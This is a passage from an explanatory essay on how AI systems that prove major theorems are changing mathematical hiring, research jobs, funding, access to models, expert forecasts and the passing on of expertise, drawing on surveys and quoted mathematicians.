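Etingof and Gerovitch would have committees rely more on talks, discussion, mentoring and collaboration, instead of treating papers alone as decisive. Talks followed by questions are better evidence because the applicant has to respond to something they didn't prepare for. Committees would learn whether an applicant understands their own theorem and works well with others. But they could overlook excellent mathematicians, some of whom think slowly, get nervous and are speaking in a second language.

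To continue the invented example, suppose 80% of exceptional applicants pass a discussion, but only 10% of the others do. If the committee gives it to all 620 people with a deep theorem, 64 exceptional applicants and 54 others pass. Someone who passes is then about 54% likely to be exceptional, which is much higher than 13% but still below the old 74%. With three professors in each one-hour discussion, the discussions would also take 1,860 hours of professors' time, while checking whether someone has a theorem takes a minute.

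An oral examination is more demanding, since the examiner chooses the subject. Glickenstein suggests asking doctoral students why a definition is natural, where a proof uses an assumption, and what goes wrong without it. For the problem about numbers from 1 to 10, an examiner could ask what happens if someone chooses only five. The theorem then fails, because none of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 divides another. Someone who has only memorized the boxes may take a while to see this. But examiners can't tell in an hour whether someone will have a good idea after two years, which is much of what a research job requires.

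The tenure-track mathematician would go furthest towards hiring for teaching, mentoring, service and working with colleagues, which they think is all that really matters now. They would end the journal system and organize research around workshops, where people earn credit by presenting parts of a machine's proof to each other. These changes would assess professors on most of what universities already pay them to do in a normal week. Some survey respondents would welcome more weight on teaching, and one of them hopes it will raise standards. But an excellent calculus teacher may have little interest in the latest results, and a department that hired only for teaching could end up with nobody able to judge those results.

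No single test replaces the theorem, so committees will probably have to combine several and spend more time on them. Harvard CMSA acknowledges that its changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. One suggestion is that departments might accept research statements that omit future plans during the transition, which would at least shorten applications. The report gives no reason for this, but an applicant who sends an unsolved problem to 50 committees risks being scooped, a fear that Kra and others have described.

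*The Dialectical Theorem* predicts that hiring committees will look for excellent communication and a contribution to human understanding, possibly by explaining mathematics that AI created. It jokingly calls this prediction the "Hiring Value Theorem" and notes that people can test it by seeing who gets hired. American departments usually make most of their offers in the new year, so most of the first appointments since the autumn's results will come in early 2027.

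### Posts, computing and access

Better criteria won't help if there are fewer jobs. One survey respondent imagines an administrator choosing between a postdoctoral grant of $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI, while the companies selling the tokens insist that the cheaper option is just as good. The respondent doesn't trust administrators to choose correctly. Comparing only the price of theorems ignores that a postdoc also teaches, helps students and may become the next professor.

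Other respondents expect grants to shrink because funders will see human mathematicians as irrelevant. One points out that accountants, administrators and boards will decide whether mathematics gets money and office space, whatever mathematicians say about understanding. Some people outside the field seem to think this way. Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame told Understanding AI about a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) says that even colleagues in the sciences seem to believe AI is an existential threat to mathematics as a profession.

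The survey collected fears and arguments, but no data on the number of jobs, applications or grants. Finding out whether universities are replacing people with computing would require the number of postdoctoral and tenure-track posts for several years before and after 2026, and some way to separate the effects of AI from those of ordinary budget cuts. One respondent said the job market was depressing even before AI.

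Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect jobs to continue. Students have had good lectures and textbooks online for years, yet universities still teach in person, and educational institutions change slowly. Donors have also endowed some posts for academic mathematics, and a university generally can't spend that money on anything else. These are good reasons to expect mathematicians to still have work in ten years, but they apply more to teaching jobs than to research jobs. A university could keep all its calculus classes and hire lecturers with no time for research to teach them.

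Access to AI is a separate problem. A top subscription costs about $2,400 a year, or 6% of that $40,000 grant before tax. The Berkeley student found a fairly large gap between free and paid models, and suggested that people without a subscription ask someone who has one to run their questions. That is kind advice, but it is hard to rely on such favours throughout a research career. One survey respondent expects that, if hiring criteria stay the same, there will be a "big class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't.

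Departments could pay for everyone's subscription. Tao (2026) reports in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* that the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences lists access to AI among its priorities. But subscriptions wouldn't cover the models that AI labs don't sell. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post carried by Planet Musings, complains that some scientists get access through personal connections, creating "haves and have-nots".

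Demand for mathematicians could also rise. Loh (2026) concludes in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* that there won't be enough people for all the jobs that need doing, in mathematics or any other industry. One survey respondent finds this about as plausible as the opposite, since keeping up with AI may take more people. Avigad thinks we need mathematics to use AI well and safely, and to keep control of our own decisions.

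AI could easily increase the total amount of human work in mathematics. If it cuts the human work on each result by 90%, but there are 20 times as many results that someone needs to understand, the total doubles. As with proof digestion, it is unclear who would pay for this work. OpenAI's October papers created a huge amount of reading for mathematicians but no new jobs. Companies might pay people to check results they intend to use, or to work on AI safety, but that is only part of the work.

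### People who have changed course

Jacob Tsimerman, who could have had almost any job in mathematics, announced on 23 July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He was speaking at a press conference for winners of the Fields Medal and other prizes, and told Understanding AI the next day that he was using the publicity to direct as many people as he could into AI safety. He was confident that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, and mostly wanted people to face that.

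In early August he helped organize a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices on the future of research and education in mathematics. The Washington Post reports that Daniel Litt gave a talk there called "The End of Mathematics", about a world in which AI produces so much research that there is little reason to keep human experts. Litt thinks this outcome is unlikely but wants mathematicians to act now to prevent it.

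Tsimerman's move strongly suggests that he takes AI seriously, but it isn't much help in predicting what students will do, because he didn't leave for lack of a post and few graduate students could get the job he took. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who also received a Fields Medal, disagreed with him. Deng expected AI to handle technical details while people came up with new theories, and thought the joy of studying mathematics would survive.

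Most young mathematicians who change course do so without announcing it publicly. One survey respondent is waiting for the profession to work out how to live with AI and will leave if it doesn't. Another worries less about getting a tenure-track job than about what value they would bring to it five or ten years later. Etingof and Gerovitch note that people with mathematics PhDs have always found good jobs outside universities, but add that every other profession now faces the same questions. A third respondent couldn't think of an argument to persuade a high-school student to take a mathematics degree, except perhaps that no other degree seemed safer from AI.

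## Whether the change is permanent

A high-school student who chooses mathematics now might not get a permanent post until about 2043, so it matters which of these changes will last. "Forever" can mean that nobody could undo a change, or that people could undo it but won't. A change can also last in some parts of mathematics but not others.

### What people could undo

Nobody can undo the theorems. Many people have copies of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone could still use the result if every AI lab closed tomorrow. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems, as Quanta Magazine reported in October. His claim goes further because it assumes people will keep running the machines. They could stop only if every company, government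 and university agreed to, so in practice they won't.

Etingof and Gerovitch write that "there is no button to opt out", and that mathematicians couldn't return to the old way of working even if AI stopped improving today. Their claim is about the whole profession, and individual projects can still do without AI. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, written by a mathematician, describes two collaborations from the summer of 2026. In one, Saul Freedman ruled out AI from the start because of its environmental and social effects. The pair solved the semiregularity problem, a question about highly symmetric networks that dozens of papers had addressed. Two colleagues then told the pair about their own failed attempt to solve it with language models. In the other, Aluna Rizzoli used an OpenAI model and a supercomputing cluster to find, in 43 hours,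 an object that the writer's group had been seeking for over two years.

Those language models date from August or earlier, and a newer one might solve the semiregularity problem. But AI's effects have stayed uneven. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin saying of OpenAI's October release, "They have annihilated my field of research." A month earlier, Baker had dozens of problems in his notebooks that the public models couldn't solve. Early in the year, Litt told the research group Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. If so, some specialties might change little for years, though a student would find it hard to guess which ones.

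Rewards are the easiest to change back, because committees set the rules for them. DeepTech quotes the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann as saying that until the end of August 2026, being first to prove a theorem was still the main criterion for appointments and promotions. A department could return to that rule next year, but doing so wouldn't make proving a hard theorem good evidence of talent again.

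People's reasons for doing mathematics may change again with each generation. In October, Strogatz told Thompson that he was "discombobulated some days" and "exhilarated some days", and that there was enormous grief. Only people who knew the old way of working can grieve for it. A child who is eight now will grow up with AI that proves theorems, and may like mathematics for reasons that don't depend on beating it. The survey of young mathematicians doesn't cover such children, since all the respondents chose the subject before the autumn of 2026. It's also possible that far fewer children will choose mathematics.

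### Forecasts and what happened

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write papers as good as the best of 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt's account. He stood to lose three times what he could win, which makes sense only if he put AI's chances at 25% or less. By February 2026 he expected to lose.

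According to *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the bet requires number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge. In April 2026, a prediction market on the bet put AI's chance of winning at 63%.

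The famous results of the autumn don't obviously settle whether the change is permanent. Alpöge worked with Claude for six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, so the AI didn't work alone. The Navier–Stokes result isn't in number theory, and Baker estimates that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for it. Litt changed his mind months before either result.

He had never dismissed AI, though in 2025 he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, in a passage that Willison reproduces. He pointed out that contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. But he also told Nature that the sceptics were wrong about AI's potential, and that he was puzzled that the models weren't already making big discoveries. According to the same article,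 models at the time could manage proofs of three or four pages at most, whereas the prose draft of the Riemann proof later ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Larger groups did no better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports the forecasts of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. According to AIgazine, their figure for 2030 was 20%. If that were spread evenly over the years, only about 4 percentage points would fall between the paper's publication in November 2025 and OpenAI's announcement in September 2026.

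In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said this question hadn't felt harder than the others. He added that how hard it was would depend on how accurate people turned out to be.

Forecasters then repeated the mistake. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that superforecasters saw a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was solved on 20 November.

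Tao's estimate of about 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis seems genuine. DeepTech dates it to a month before the proof, and Williams, who links to a video of Tao, also gives 2050. Williams says Tao "speculated", so it may have been a casual guess more than a considered forecast. If DeepTech's date is right, Alpöge and Claude, who began on 6 October, were probably already at work by then.

There was one public sign that autumn. According to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Mathematics* (2026), AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by 19 October. The Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of every nontrivial zero at 1/2, while this weaker statement only keeps the real parts below some fixed number less than 1, which could be 0.99. Tao's predictions aren't always too slow. In 2023 he predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author on research by 2026, and The Decoder judges that he was right.

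Some forecasts that look wrong have not yet resolved. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median answer of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. None of this autumn's proofs has met both conditions.

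Someone who had thought it equally likely that the superforecasters' 10% was right and that the true chance was 50% should favour the higher figure by five to one after the Riemann proof. That is a big change for one event, but the other missed forecasts add less than they seem to, because the forecasters were all watching the same models and probably made the same mistake. People also remember surprises better than forecasts of breakthroughs that never came.

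It would be reasonable to expect the next famous problem to be solved sooner than the experts predict, and to be less sure of any date. The missed forecasts are much weaker evidence about whether AI will choose good questions or whether universities will keep hiring, because they concerned well-defined problems whose solutions a computer can check.

### Where people think this is going

Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI will soon far surpass professional mathematicians, partly because earlier claims about its limits proved wrong. He told Understanding AI that people first said a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, then that one good at contests would never do research. So he was sceptical when others said AI wouldn't be good at building theories. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI agreed that mathematicians tend to judge AI by today's models and ignore the trend. But in August he also thought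 the evidence was consistent with either continued progress or a limit on AI's ability to come up with new ideas.

That month the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued the other side in Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", and that the models' results so far were either counterexamples or known techniques applied where experts hadn't thought to use them. They considered these results relatively easy because none had needed an extensive new theory.

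Much of this was out of date by the end of November. The Riemann proof isn't a counterexample, and mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859. The best models are now clearly as good as experienced mathematicians at proving theorems.

The claim about new theory has held up better. Alpöge says Claude imitated a known method using a very long chain of standard steps, which sounds like recombination on an enormous scale. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it contains. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem because they were pretty sure it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Either the proof contains something like that and nobody has identified it yet, or the problem didn't need it.

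Schneier and his co-author ended their title with "at Least Not Yet" and guessed that AI would become capable of truly novel mathematics "sooner rather than later", so their disagreement with Tsimerman is mostly about timing.

Baker calls the change "seismic and irreversible" and expects AI to become at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive. He thinks debating whether AI is good or bad for mathematics is as unhelpful as debating whether nuclear weapons are good or bad, since both exist. He would rather ask how to adapt and how to protect what people could otherwise lose permanently. He is angry and in mourning, but also cautiously optimistic because he thinks people will still want to understand mathematics.

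One of his reasons for optimism is weak. He writes that there will always be problems even the best AI can't solve, which he calls "in some sense" a theorem of Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. But people working from the same axioms can't settle those statements either, so the theorem gives them no advantage over a machine.

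Others expect mathematics to come out stronger. DeepTech reports that Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist, called the Riemann proof a good omen and the start of a new era. He expects mathematics to become more like physics or chemistry, where machines give the answer and people then work out the reasons. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, calls AI a transformative chapter in the history of mathematics, but not the last. Tao believes that deciding which results matter and how to present them could leave mathematicians better prepared for future changes.

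There is some evidence for this view. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a non-sofic group in August by connecting two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who then quickly wrote a paper that simplified the result and built on it. Thom said that the new concepts had come from people engaging with the proof. But Kun and Thom already knew the subject thoroughly, so this is good evidence only as long as there are people who know it that well.

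Even the optimists disagree about what mathematicians would do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same newspaper that hundreds of people might work on one problem with AI, as in software engineering. Mathematics might also become like physics, with AI models in place of particle accelerators, or like running a museum, with people choosing from the machines' discoveries. The museum model could benefit mathematics but hurt most mathematicians, because a museum needs far fewer curators than visitors.

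### The comparison with calculators

According to DeepTech, some senior mathematicians reassure younger ones by pointing out that calculators and computers didn't put mathematicians out of work. Jordan Ellenberg argued in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, which Understanding AI quotes, that once a laptop can do something, mathematicians stop calling it mathematics and move on. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent years calculating π to 707 decimal places and made an error at the 528th. A laptop can now do this calculation in well under a second, and nobody would call it research. Yu Deng likewise expects mathematicians to keep widening what they count as technical detail.

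A calculator can help only once somebody has turned the question into arithmetic. It can't choose the question or write the proof, so faster arithmetic didn't change most of a mathematician's job. Hackaday's *Where Is Mathematics Going?* (2025) summarizes a talk whose speaker thought the "computer as calculator" had affected mathematics less than you might expect. He said that language models that generate mathematics and programs that check it were new uses for computers in research. Tim Chartier of Davidson College told Coda Story that until now, only research mathematicians could advance the subject.

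People may move on to choosing problems and building theories. In Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), broadcast in March, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University said she had seen no examples of AI coming up with problems or new mathematical worlds to explore. In June, Bubeck said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that the models "don't have broader agendas". The most famous results since then concern problems that people had posed long before, so they neither contradict Riehl and Bubeck nor show that AI would be bad at posing problems.

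The calculator comparison also leaves out human computers, the people whom observatories, insurers and armies employed to do calculations until machines replaced them entirely. Mathematicians were safe because arithmetic was only a small part of their work. A mathematician whose main strength is technical proof may have more in common with the human computers.

The speed of the change makes it worse. Computers took over calculation across several decades, which gave people time to train for something else. AI has advanced in less time than it takes to earn a doctorate. Understanding AI notes that leading AI models were still struggling with arithmetic three years before the summer of 2026.

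### Expertise that nobody passes on

Litt said in August that the worst case, though unlikely, is that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". Quanta Magazine quotes a similar warning that, without adaptation, there would be "just no more math in 50 years".

Fifty years is about right for the extreme case. Suppose a specialty has 200 experts, spread evenly over 40-year careers, so five retire each year. If it stops training anyone, it will have 150 experts after ten years, 100 after 20 and none after 40. For most of that time, people could reverse the decline because some experts would still be there to teach newcomers. A specialty with only six experts could lose its last teacher much sooner.

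Papers would survive, but they leave out a lot of what experts know, some of which is hard to write down. Riehl told Science Friday that at 41 she was a much better mathematician than she had been 20 years earlier, partly because her failed attempts had taught her which approaches to try on similar problems. Litt said on the same programme that the most influential mathematics is often a philosophy that someone spreads through a community, and that it may not even be precise.

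People have revived neglected subjects before. Invariant theory, the study of expressions that stay the same when you change coordinates, faded after David Hilbert solved its main problems around 1890. In the 1960s David Mumford returned to Hilbert's papers and built a new theory from them. But Mumford had trained in algebraic geometry, a thriving neighbouring field, and nobody would have that advantage if every field lost its experts at once.

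A machine that explains as well as the one Litt imagined could teach the lost material, so the loss might not be permanent. Somebody would still have to want to spend years learning from it, and would probably need an income meanwhile. Collas says one of the pressing questions is whether anyone will keep funding the slow work of building shared understanding.

Maintaining expertise is easier than reviving it, and mostly means paying people while they train. Josephine Yu, a colleague of Baker's, wrote that graduate students "need time and space to struggle", and that AI was burning the ladders for the next generation. DeepTech reported that in November the German Mathematical Society called on the profession to create better conditions for young researchers. In October, the Simons Foundation had announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund workshops, checks of AI-assisted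 results and work on professional norms. One commenter on Tao's blog thought the same money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

Cuts to graduate programmes also threaten those ladders. Boston Review reported in June that they had eliminated 200 mathematics PhD places in the United States that year. Restoring those places would cost $40 million in stipends alone, assuming $40,000 a year per student for five years. That is nearly three times the funding for the Simons programme.

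Teaching jobs could also preserve a good deal of expertise if they left time for research. To hold the imaginary specialty at half its size, universities would have to train and keep only five new experts every two years.
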